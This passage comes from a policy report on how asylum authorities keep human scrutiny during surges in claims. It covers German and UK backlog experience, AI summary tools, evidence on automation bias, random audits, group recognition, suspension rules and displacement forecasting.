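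As a safeguard, BAMF had the person who decided a claim also check the interview record. In this case that second person added no real scrutiny, and the failure did not depend on software. BAMF then searched 2,000 similar files and found no comparable case.

### What file reviews and courts found afterwards

BAMF later reviewed many of the grants it had made on paper. It completed 81,076 of these reviews in 2020, according to the Bundesregierung's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2020*. It left 77,830 grants in place, withdrew 310 (0.4%) and revoked 2,936. BAMF withdraws a grant when someone should never have received protection, while revocation usually means that circumstances have changed since the grant. Where the review included a new interview, 99.5% of grants stayed in place.

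This is strong evidence that less scrutiny need not produce more wrong grants. BAMF had used the written procedure only for groups whose claims almost always succeeded, and only when it had no doubts about the person's identity. But these reviews covered only grants, and the government left refusals to the courts.

Applicants won a rising share of the court cases decided on the merits, from 12.6% in 2015 to 29.4% in 2016 and 40.8% in 2017, according to Bundestag papers. The 2017 rate was 62% for Syrians and 61% for Afghans.

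These rates overstate how often BAMF was wrong. In 2017, 45.5% of asylum suits ended without a ruling on the merits, so applicants won only about 22% of all completed suits. The mix of nationalities had also changed since 2015. Many Syrians who sued already had subsidiary protection and wanted full refugee status, so a win did not mean that BAMF had tried to send them back to a war. Still, a threefold rise in two years strongly suggests that the quality of decisions fell.

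Syrian claims were easy to grant from paperwork alone because most applicants had fled the same war. Afghan claims depended more on each person's story, so a short interview or a poorly trained interviewer could do more damage. A farmer who left partly because he feared armed groups and partly because his harvests failed would probably be in the same position as the Afghans.

The surge in claims also reached the courts. According to Bundestag papers, they had 193,341 asylum suits pending by mid-April 2017, more than the 165,099 cases still open at BAMF at the end of May.

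### The UK's 2023 backlog drive

In February 2023 a record number of people in the UK, more than 139,000, were waiting for an initial asylum decision, according to a report from the inspectorate that Tuckett now heads. The government had promised to clear the older claims by the end of that year, and the Home Office made more than four times as many initial decisions in 2023 as in 2022.

The department recruited over 800 decision-makers in about nine months without testing whether they could analyse evidence, make decisions or write. It also set a two-hour limit for interviews. The department says it has allowed more time since November 2024, but over three quarters of the caseworkers who answered Tuckett's survey in 2025 said two hours was not enough.

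Some of the time saved was then spent on further interviews. When interviews had no time limit, an earlier inspection found that 2.1% of them needed a further interview. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.74% did.

Tuckett's figures for the main adult units show how the quality of sampled decisions changed after the drive. The last two periods overlap.

| 12 months to | Satisfactory | Serious errors, but outcome probably right | Outcome probably wrong |
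|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| March 2025 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| October 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

Between July 2019 and December 2020, the satisfactory share had met or narrowly missed the 75% target. The fall in quality therefore looks real, although the Home Office's checks are themselves unreliable. Whether more people got the wrong decision is less clear. The share of outcomes that were probably wrong stayed close to 7%, and Tuckett gives no figure from before the surge for comparison. That share also includes some cases that failed on matters such as safeguarding, even where the outcome may have been right.

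Both grants and refusals included mistakes. In 2025 Home Office specialists reviewed 47 grants, found that 37 rested on too little evidence, and concluded that those decisions were probably wrong. But the applicants may still have had valid claims. The German reviews confirmed nearly all of the grants that BAMF had made without an interview.

The tribunals then came under pressure, as they had in Germany. New asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to more than 29,000 in 2023–24. By March 2025 the tribunal that hears them had 73,000 open asylum and human rights cases, almost five times as many as in 2019–20, according to the National Audit Office's *Four critical requirements needed for a fair efficient asylum system*. More decisions would have led to more appeals whatever their quality, but some refusals were also flawed. In 74% of the cases in 2024 where the Home Office checked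 a refusal before the hearing and withdrew it, the decision had been wrong or partly flawed.

### When the software arrived

In both countries, managers dealt with the peak mainly by cutting training, interviews and paperwork. Most of the software came later. BAMF introduced its dialect tool in 2017, after the Franco A. case, and the Home Office began testing its language model tools in 2024, after the 2023 drive. Managers could respond differently to a future surge because the tools are already in place.

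Staff may not wait for approved tools. In Tuckett's survey, 38 of 252 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones in interviews or decisions. Inspectors found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

A story that a 2026 UK trial of AI on the asylum backlog caused serious errors appears to come from the Home Office's 2024 pilots. Before the AI summaries in those pilots were used, specialists removed the ones they judged faulty, so the pilots are not evidence that mistakes affected any decision.

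Supporters of these tools argue that they would protect human review in a surge, because officers could spend the time saved on difficult cases. Users disagree about how much time the tools save. Of the 137 decision-makers who rated their effect on productivity, 55 said it was positive and 38 said it was not. Managers also decide how officers use any time saved. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, the same month the policy search reached every unit. There is no evidence that one led to the other, but a higher target can mean that officers use the time saved to decide more cases rather than to spend longer on difficult ones.

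### An office with 1,000 hours a week

Suppose an asylum office has 1,000 caseworker hours a week and spends 10 hours on each claim, so it can decide all 100 claims it receives each week. Then claims triple to 300 a week and stay there for a year.

The table compares four responses. In the software row, each claim takes an hour less, the sum of the 23 minutes saved in the UK's summary pilot and the 37 minutes saved in its policy search pilot. Nobody has tested the two together, so adding the savings is generous. In the hiring row, the office triples its staff at once, but the new staff contribute nothing for 30 weeks, or about seven months.

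| Response | Hours per claim | Decisions per week | Undecided claims after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10 | 100 | 10,400 |
| Use software | 9 | 111 | about 9,800 |
| Decide everything at once | 3 hours 20 minutes | 300 | 0 |
| Triple the staff | 10 | 100, then 300 | 6,000 |

The software reduces the number of undecided claims by about 600, from 10,400. It has a larger effect on waiting times, cutting the wait for someone who applies at the end of the year from 104 weeks to about 88. But it would have to save 6 hours and 40 minutes per claim for reviewers to keep up with 300 claims a week without reducing scrutiny. Much better software might do that one day, but the UK pilots saved far less time.

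Managers are therefore likely to shorten reviews, whatever software they have. Even if the share of wrong decisions stays at 7%, an office that goes from deciding 100 claims a week to 300 will make 21 wrong decisions a week instead of seven. Any rise in the error rate would add to that number.

The argument about freeing time for hard cases is much stronger if the office can also sort claims. Suppose 80% of the new caseload comes from a group whose claims nearly always succeed, and an officer can approve each of these on paper in two hours. The 240 clear claims then take 480 hours a week, which leaves 8 hours and 40 minutes for each of the other 60. If only 20% of claims are clear, each of the rest gets 3 hours and 40 minutes, barely more than without sorting.

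Germany's Syrian cases resembled the first situation. A surge of people with mixed reasons for leaving would probably be closer to the second.

### How people use a machine's verdict

When officers have less time, how they treat the software's output matters more. Aviation research provided some early evidence of automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, while students without the aid missed it 3% of the time. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

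Experiments in public administration give less uniform results. For a 2023 paper, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands using an invented personnel decision about teachers. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

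The second experiment did find selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. Whether the advice came from a person or a machine made no significant difference. Selective adherence could lead an asylum officer to accept a fraud flag on one nationality and question the same flag on another.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly pursued parents over childcare benefits, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers thought officials had become more alert to such bias. That is encouraging, but comparing trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert doesn't rule out that people trust both too much.

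People can also reject good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge ten written accounts each of events such as operations and car accidents. Before judging each account, participants saw a fictitious lie detector's verdict and a number for its confidence. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

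Participants followed the accurate detector more than the poor one. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they moved away from it, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. The sliding scale they used may partly explain this, since a verdict near the end of the scale leaves little room to move except towards the middle. The scale would not explain why they moved further from verdicts of lying. Overall, their changes either reduced the detector's accuracy or had no effect on it.

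In an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe, a program alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its judgments. In another, people who chose to see a lie detector's result were more likely to accept a finding that someone was lying than people who were shown the result without asking. If officers behave the same way, those who already doubt an applicant may be the most likely both to consult such a tool and to act on its result.

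This evidence that a human check on lie detection is weak comes from volunteers, not officials. Most people assume that others are honest and dislike calling someone a liar. Asylum officers question people's accounts for a living, so they may be less reluctant to accept an accusation. Unlike the volunteers, they can also ask follow-up questions.

Time pressure makes mistakes harder to catch. In a 2022 paper, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues gave people between 10 and 25 seconds to accept or correct a model's prediction about a student's results. People corrected the model's mistakes more often when they had more time. The size of the effect may differ in an asylum office, where reviews take hours rather than seconds. But officers with less time will probably also miss more errors, because they can't check pages they don't have time to read.

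### Applicants unlike those in the data

A surge in claims can also change who applies, so software may have to assess people who differ from those in its training data, a problem called distribution shift. For example, age estimation software may be used on faces aged by sun and hunger. No authority is known to have tested its systems on people displaced by climate change, so the effects below, apart from the findings on dialects, are inferred from how the systems work.

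Riemer, Rau and Schalast (2026), in *Registration of the asylum application*, report that Germany's dialect recognition software did poorly in 2022 on Arabic from countries with many local varieties, such as Yemen and Sudan. BAMF, the German migration office, replies that it uses the Arabic test only for speakers of the major dialects. But staff use the software when they are unsure where someone comes from, so they may not know beforehand whether an applicant speaks one of those dialects.

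Lost papers could mislead a visa model. In past files, a missing bank statement or land title may often have accompanied a weak application, and the model would learn that connection. After a flood, an applicant may lack the same documents only because their house was under water. The model would treat this applicant like one with a weak application unless its developers had added information about the flood.

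A model trained on past asylum decisions could misjudge the farmer for a similar reason. If officers had usually refused people who talked about failed harvests, his words about rain and crops would count against him, even if his account of the gunmen was strong. A current language model could avoid that mistake if it has his full interview and a country report written after the fighting began.

A disaster can also raise the risk scores of people it did not affect. Suppose 1,000 people from a country visit Europe each year and 20 overstay. Then a cyclone closes the country's main airport and destroys thousands of homes, and 80 visitors overstay that year, raising the rate from 2% to 8%. If a visa office gives extra checks to any nationality above 5%, everyone from the country will face them the next year, including people from regions the storm missed. Those checks may lead to more refusals,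 and if the office counts refusals as a sign of risk, it can keep treating the nationality as high-risk after the emergency ends.

The higher score might be partly right, since people whose homes are still in ruins may have good reason not to go back. But it would be little help in assessing an accountant from an undamaged city. If the office used a three-year average instead, the rate would be 4% and the country would stay below the threshold, but the office would be slower to notice a lasting change.

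People have trouble with unfamiliar cases too. BAMF's short courses prepared staff for easy cases, and the agency had to lengthen them when the caseload became more varied. An experienced officer may notice that a claim is unlike the others and ask the applicant about it, but in a surge many of the officers reading risk scores will be new. A risk score looks the same whether or not the conditions behind it have changed, unless its developers have built in a warning.

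## Forms of oversight that could hold in a surge

If claims triple and an authority gains no staff, its officers have a third as much time for each claim. A safeguard that depends on officers spending extra time on every file will then fail when the most people need it. Safeguards have a better chance of lasting if they take about the same work however many claims arrive, or if they reduce the number of claims that need a long review.

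### Deciding about groups instead of individuals

Under group recognition, officials decide once whether a country or district is dangerous, instead of judging the danger separately in every file, so each extra claim adds much less work.

The EU did something similar for people fleeing Ukraine. Its temporary protection scheme grants residence rather than refugee status, but applicants don't have to prove that they are personally in danger. The Council of the EU traces the scheme to 2001, after the wars in the Western Balkans, and says one aim was to reduce pressure on national asylum systems. Governments left it unused for two decades, even during the 2015 refugee crisis, then activated it eight days after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. By the end of that year, about four million people had temporary protection. The EU and its neighbours received roughly a million ordinary asylum applications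 during the same year.

The total had since risen slowly to 4.43 million by the end of July 2026 (Cuomo, 2026, in *Eurostat*). Euromaidan Press' *A record 4.41 million Ukrainians are under EU protection* (2026) counts 7.1 million decisions since March 2022, about 2.7 million of which are no longer active because people went home, moved on or changed status.

The group eligible for temporary protection was unusually easy to define. The Brussels Times' *Over 4.3 million Ukrainians in EU under temporary protection* puts the share of Ukrainian citizens above 98%, so a passport usually settled the matter. Even so, some people registered in two countries, and the European Commission had to build a shared platform to find the duplicates. Many foreign students who fled the same war did not qualify. The status also expires in March 2028 unless governments extend it again, so millions of people may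 need another permit at the same time.

Brazil went further and gave Venezuelans full refugee status. In June 2019 its refugee committee, CONARE, found serious and widespread human rights violations in Venezuela, which brought Venezuelans within the Cartagena definition of a refugee. CONARE had recognised 263 Venezuelans before 5 December, when it recognised 21,432 in one day, as Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Grants Asylum to 21,000 Venezuelans in a Single Day* (2019) reports.

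To find eligible people, CONARE used software that compared asylum claims with over a million border movements and with residence records, according to Jubilut and Jarochinski Silva in *Group recognition of Venezuelans in Brazil*. The software looked for adult Venezuelans who had no residence permit, had not left Brazil and had no grounds for exclusion.

CONARE's minutes, *Ata da Vigésima Reunião Extraordinária do Comitê Nacional para os Refugiados* (2023), show how a later round narrowed down the files.

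| Filter | Files removed | Files left |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuelans over 16 with an identity document on file | – | 30,754 |
| Police or Interpol alert, or departure without return | 1,241 | 29,513 |
| Already had a residence permit | 4,732 | 24,781 |
| Asylum registration expired more than six months earlier | 4,655 | 20,126 |
| Other problems, especially no proof of nationality | 139 | 19,987 |

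The committee recognised the remaining 19,987 people in one vote. Staff had planned to check only a sample by hand but ended up checking every file, about 30,000 in roughly 21 days. In all of 2022, CONARE had decided only about 5,800 cases, according to ASILE (2023), a research project on asylum systems.

People who did not fit the filters fared worse. Officials took an expired registration as a sign that the applicant had lost interest, and nearly 17,000 more Venezuelan files were due to be closed for that reason. A public defender objected that police offices had shut during the pandemic and that an appointment in Boa Vista, near the Venezuelan border, still took about seven months. UNHCR's representative also worried that people whose files were closed could apply again but would go to the back of a slow queue. Jubilut and Jarochinski Silva add that the government did not explain whether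 it gave priority to vulnerable people or whether Indigenous Venezuelans were included.

A fair criticism of group recognition is that it only helps groups a government is willing to name. Brazil took more than four years to name Venezuelans. In 2025 it recognised 8,475 people by simplified procedures and only 471 individually, according to UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Brazil* (2026). Cubans, whom those procedures did not cover, had 65,949 claims waiting that year. But Cubans would have waited even longer if officers had also had to interview those 8,475 people.

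### Could an authority define a climate-affected group?

A group definition needs a boundary an official can check. Storms and floods come close to providing one because they have a date, and satellite images show within days which districts were under water.

US law already lets the government give Temporary Protected Status to people who are in the United States when an earthquake, flood, drought or other environmental disaster strikes their country, if that country requests it and temporarily cannot take them back. Hondurans and Nicaraguans got the status after Hurricane Mitch in 1998. Officials covered everyone of both nationalities who was already in the United States, including people from towns the hurricane had missed, so they did not have to draw a boundary around the affected area. But the status covers only people who arrived by a set date, so it does not help anyone who flees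 later. Protection for Hondurans and Nicaraguans was also supposed to be temporary, but successive governments renewed it for more than twenty years before the Trump administration moved to end it in 2025.

Drought is harder. Suppose a state protects everyone from districts where the harvest failed in three of the last five years. A farmer from one of these districts qualifies, but a neighbour across the district line, who has had two failed harvests and is threatened by the same gunmen, does not. If the farmer leaves after the second failure instead of the third, he doesn't qualify either. He would also have to prove which district he came from, and if he has lost his land title, a dialect report won't be enough.

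A definition based on armed groups' control of a district would probably work better, with the drought as evidence of how bad conditions are. That fits the African and Latin American refugee definitions. For people leaving a place that is slowly drying out in peacetime, a visa ballot like Tuvalu's looks more practical than group recognition, because nobody has to decide which applicants the climate displaced.

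### Software that can approve but never refuse

Brazil's committee could recognise a Venezuelan as a refugee without an interview but had to hold one before refusing. Canada's visitor visa models follow a similar rule. This is meant to limit software to the less dangerous kind of mistake, since a wrong approval lets someone stay who did not qualify, while a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution.

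This holds up well in a surge because each automated approval frees an officer's time. In the earlier example of an office with 1,000 caseworker hours and 300 claims a week, software that approved 60% of claims would leave caseworkers 8 hours and 20 minutes for each of the other 120.

Wrong approvals need not be common, as Germany's reviews of its questionnaire grants showed, though those results say little about a more mixed caseload.

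Fraud is the more serious worry, because people will learn what the software approves. A rule based on what applicants write is easy to exploit, since anyone can copy a successful statement. Brazil's rule relied more on records that applicants had not created, such as those of border crossings. But such a rule favours people whose documents are in order, who are not always the people in most danger.

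Random interviews would help detect fraud, especially when many applicants use the same invented story. If an authority interviewed one in twenty of the people its software would approve, a single impostor would have a 95% chance of avoiding an interview, but 40 clients who bought the same story from one office would have only a 13% chance of all avoiding one.

The people whom the software does not approve face a different risk. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 claims are well founded, and that the software approves 600, 594 of them correctly. Of the 400 left for officers, 206 are well founded, or about half. A woman with a strong claim and no passport is in the same danger at home as before, but her officer may now doubt her more, knowing that about half the claims in the pile are unfounded.

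ASILE reports that many Venezuelan claims in Brazil stalled because the files held too little information to match against government databases. Decisions made in the first nine and a half months of 2022 had taken 3.7 years on average.

An authority could reduce the suspicion by sending officers some files that the software would have approved, without marking them. In the example, 60 such files would add 15% to the officers' work. The officers' decisions on these files would also show whether they agree with the software when they don't know its result. The authority should also publish the approve-only rule, preferably in a law. ICE changed its detention software so that it could no longer recommend release, and told no one outside the agency. An immigration department could change an approval tool just as quietly.

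### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, specialists check a random sample of outputs against the original material, and the failure rate in the sample gives an estimate for the rest. For example, 203 checks on the UK's AI summaries of asylum interviews found 45 failures.

That is a failure rate of 22%. If the Home Office chose the 203 at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 28%. The published figures don't show how it chose them, and they leave 19 of them unexplained. If all 19 had failed, the rate would be 32%.

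How precisely a random sample measures the overall failure rate depends almost entirely on how many summaries are checked, not on how many the tool produces. Open Rights Group's objection that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries therefore matters little for estimating that rate. If the tool had produced 210,000 summaries instead of an estimated 70,000, the same 203 checks would have covered only 0.1% of them, but the interval would still run from 17% to 28%. This makes auditing one of the few safeguards that need not take more work in a surge.

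Rare errors are another matter. The table shows what different numbers of checks can reveal.

| Random checks | 95% interval if 22% fail | Chance of finding at least one error that affects 1 case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13–35% | 5% |
| 200 | 17–28% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 19–25% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 21–24% | 95% |

If one summary in 1,000 leaves out an account of torture, that affects 70 people in 70,000 cases and 210 in 210,000. An auditor who checks 200 summaries will probably find no such omission. Even if an auditor checked 203 and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 1,000 people in 70,000.

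If each check takes 72 minutes, roughly the time UK caseworkers needed to review a transcript without the tool, 203 checks take about 240 hours and 3,000 take 3,600. Adding a targeted search to the random sample would take less time than expanding the sample. Software could look for transcripts that mention torture where the summary does not, and specialists could read those. This search finds the worst mistakes, but the random sample is still needed for an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

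An overall failure rate is also weak evidence about any one group. If ten of the 203 summaries came from Tigrinya speakers and two of those failed, the failure rate for Tigrinya would be 20%, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. To learn whether the tool does worse in ten particular languages, the Home Office would need about 200 checks in each.

Auditors should mark caseworkers' summaries in the same way as the software's. Otherwise, nobody can say whether a 22% failure rate is worse than what tired caseworkers produce. Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* cites the National Audit Office's finding that 42% of sampled UK asylum decisions in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors", but that figure covers decisions rather than summaries, so the two rates can't be compared directly. Two people should mark each file separately, since Home Office reviewers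 have often disagreed about the department's own quality checks.

The UK could extend audits to its policy search tool with little extra work. Norris told Parliament that the department logs every question officers ask the tool.

Audits are at risk in a surge because managers can move the auditors onto casework. According to EIN's summary of the 2025 inspection of UK asylum casework, opportunities to review performance often came second to productivity goals. An audit team outside the asylum department, with its own budget, would be harder to reassign.

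### Letting applicants correct the output

Illingworth points out that in the UK, an asylum seeker can correct the record of her interview but cannot see the summary of it. If the authority sent her the summary before deciding, she could correct mistakes that a specialist might miss, such as a statement that she went to the police when it was her cousin who went.

This safeguard grows with the caseload, because every new claim comes with an applicant who has a strong reason to check it. Officials would still have to read the replies. In the office with 300 claims a week, if 22% of applicants sent a correction and each took half an hour to deal with, that would take 33 of the 1,000 caseworker hours. If every applicant sent one, it would take 150 hours, which is significant but much less than reading every transcript a second time would take.

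Because the transcript and recording remain, an officer can see whether a correction matches what the applicant originally said. This should help address any objection from officials that some applicants would use the chance to improve a weak story. The case for secrecy is stronger for other tools, such as software that checks passports for forgery. Showing a forger why the software flagged his passport would help him make a better one, so an authority might disclose the result and the disputed fact but not the method.

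Many applicants cannot read English, have no lawyer and may be ill or frightened, so they could miss errors in the summary. If an officer treats silence as agreement, an applicant who missed an error will be worse off than if she had never seen the summary. The rule would therefore have to forbid officers from holding silence against anyone. Software could translate the summary into her language or read it aloud, but a translation error could hide the mistake she is supposed to find.

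Honkonen's committee also wants fast legal channels for contesting AI-generated evidence, and more legal aid for disputes about algorithms. Both would need money and lawyers in proportion to the number of claims, so they are much more likely to fail in a surge than the right to see a summary.

### Agreeing in advance when to switch a tool off

During a surge, managers will be reluctant to stop using a tool that saves time. An authority could decide beforehand what would make it stop using the tool, as researchers do in clinical trials. Before a trial begins, the researchers set rules for when it should stop. An independent committee then reviews the results as they come in and recommends stopping if patients on the new drug do badly enough under those rules.

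Asylum authorities use expiry dates in a similar way. CONARE approved its finding on Venezuela for one year, after which it had to review the finding or let it lapse. The EU's AI Act will also require authorities to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights, but it doesn't set an error rate at which they must act.

For a summary tool, the rule might be that specialists check 200 random summaries a month, and the authority suspends the tool if they find 30 or more failures or don't finish the checks. If the true failure rate were 9%, the rate in the Home Office's pilot, chance would trigger a needless suspension only about once in 250 months. If the true rate were 22%, the rule would catch the problem in more than 99 months out of 100. Suspending the tool over unfinished checks matters at least as much as the failure limit, because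 otherwise the authority could most easily avoid bad results by not checking.

Suspension takes the tool away when the office is busiest. With the time savings measured in the UK pilots, the loss would be small, since the office with 1,000 hours a week would go from 111 decisions a week back to 100. But if a better tool saved six hours of every ten, suspension would cut the same office from 250 decisions a week to 100, and ministers would probably not allow it. A suspension rule is therefore credible only while the office can manage without the tool. As tools improve, the authority would need a fallback, such as an older version that had passed its audits.

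Managers could also weaken the rule by marking more generously or by raising the limit. An outside body should therefore do the marking, or at least re-mark some of the files. After a suspension, officers would have to recheck refusals they had made with the tool's help, starting with those of people facing removal.

### Outside inspectors and researchers

Sampling files takes an inspector about as much work in a surge as in a quiet year. UNHCR (2023) is the first public audit of how the UK decides asylum claims from people in detention. Open Rights Group wants the borders inspectorate to audit the Home Office's AI tools and publish the results, but the government has no plans for an independent audit.

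Inspectors need access that outsiders often don't get. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by the UK's information regulator, let the Home Office withhold material about how it evaluated its asylum AI pilots. The regulator accepted that the material concerned government policymaking and that the department had received some of it in confidence.

Researchers can get around this when a country publishes its decisions, as Canada does. Refugee claims there tripled from about 58,000 in 2019 to 174,000 in 2024, but the tribunal had funding for only 85,000 decisions in the 2024–25 financial year. In March 2026 Parliament responded by ending tribunal hearings for anyone who claims more than a year after first entering Canada. An officer now assesses these cases instead, usually on paper, with no appeal on the merits. The government argued that genuine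 refugees claim promptly.

Rehaag (2026), in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, tested this on 28,852 published decisions from 2006 to 2025, using language models for most of the reading. A small model that anyone can download, running on one server, sorted each decision by the timing, grounds and result of the claim. It processed the first 30,467 in about seventeen hours. A person spending fifteen minutes on each would need nearly five years.

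Rehaag checked the small model's answers by having a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5, read 600 of the same decisions. The two models agreed on the outcome in all but one case and on timing in 91%. Rehaag then read 125 other decisions in full and found all but two of the small model's answers defensible. But Rehaag was the only human checker, knew what results were expected, and judged only whether each answer was reasonable.

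About one in nine claims with clear dates were made after more than a year, and the tribunal accepted at least 98 of these. Gender, sexual orientation or gender identity was at issue in 41.5% of late claims, compared with 31.1% of prompt ones. At the tribunal's appeal division, late claimants whose cases involved these issues won 28% of the time, compared with 19% for other late claimants.

The study shows that a rule designed to save time took hearings and appeals away from people for whom they had often mattered. The government was partly right, because most people did claim within a year, and late claims on other grounds did worse on appeal than prompt ones, which fits the view that they are weaker on average. The published decisions are also an unusual sample, since most of the first-instance ones are refusals and the tribunal stopped publishing first-instance decisions in 2020.

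Researchers could easily analyse three times as many decisions this way, but only if the decisions are published, and Canada does not publish the paper assessments that late claimants now get. The study also came out seven months after the law had passed. If authorities released decisions every month, with a note of which software officers had used, researchers could repeat the analysis during a surge. A persecutor might recognise someone from the published details. Removing names and dates reduces that risk but makes research harder, which is partly why Rehaag could not tell whether a claim was late in 27% of cases. Secure access to the full files would give approved researchers some of the missing information.

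### Forecasting arrivals to hire early

All of these safeguards would be easier to keep if staff numbers could rise before claims did. Several organisations try to forecast displacement. Gudur's *Efficiency at What Cost?* traces the EU asylum agency's early warning system to 2012. The system now uses machine learning to predict applications. A 2022 paper by Marcello Carammia, Stefano Iacus and Teddy Wilkin describes the method, which combines official statistics with data on news events and internet searches to forecast up to four weeks ahead.

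Four weeks' notice is enough to find beds and book interpreters, but not to hire caseworkers, since a new one in the UK takes about seven months to become fully effective. An authority could use that time to call up people it has already trained. The EU agency can draw on a reserve of 500 national experts, and a country could keep a reserve of its own.

UNHCR's Project Jetson, an experiment that began in 2017, forecast displacement inside Somalia at least a month ahead. Goat prices were a useful signal because families sell their goats before a journey the animals would not survive. The Danish Refugee Council has a model that forecasts displacement from individual countries one to three years ahead. The council has reported that more than half of its one-year forecasts came within 10% of the figure later recorded.

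That level of accuracy is easier to reach than it seems. Suppose a country has 2 million displaced people and 150,000 more flee during the year. A forecast of no change would miss by only 7%, even though 150,000 new arrivals could overwhelm a small neighbour. The model's forecasts also include people displaced within their own country, who are the majority, so an asylum office in Lisbon or Vienna cannot use the forecasts to predict its own caseload.

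False alarms would still be common. If five of 100 countries of origin were going to produce a surge next year, a system that warned of four of them and wrongly warned of a tenth of the other 95 would give about 14 warnings, of which four would be right. An authority that trained extra staff after each warning would often have too many. But the extra staff could work through the backlog, and the mistake would cost the authority money, whereas software that wrongly flags a person harms that person.

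A government can also use a forecast to keep people out. If it knows that a drought will probably push families towards its border in spring, it could open a reception centre, or send patrols, demand visas or pay a neighbouring country to stop them. In February 2024 Canada went back to requiring visas from most Mexican visitors because asylum claims were rising. Canada was reacting to claims already made, but a forecast would let a government act before anyone had left home. Honkonen's committee supports forecasting climate migration for humanitarian planning. The EU's January 2026 migration strategy calls for AI in both forecasting and border procedures.

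No technical fix can separate these uses, because both need the same forecasts. A law could limit the forecasts to agencies that house people and decide claims, but a government could repeal it or informally ask those agencies for the figures. Publishing the forecasts is a stronger check, because a government that had seen the figures a year earlier would struggle to claim that events were unforeseeable when it asked the EU for permission to relax its asylum rules. Aid groups could also use the published forecasts to prepare.
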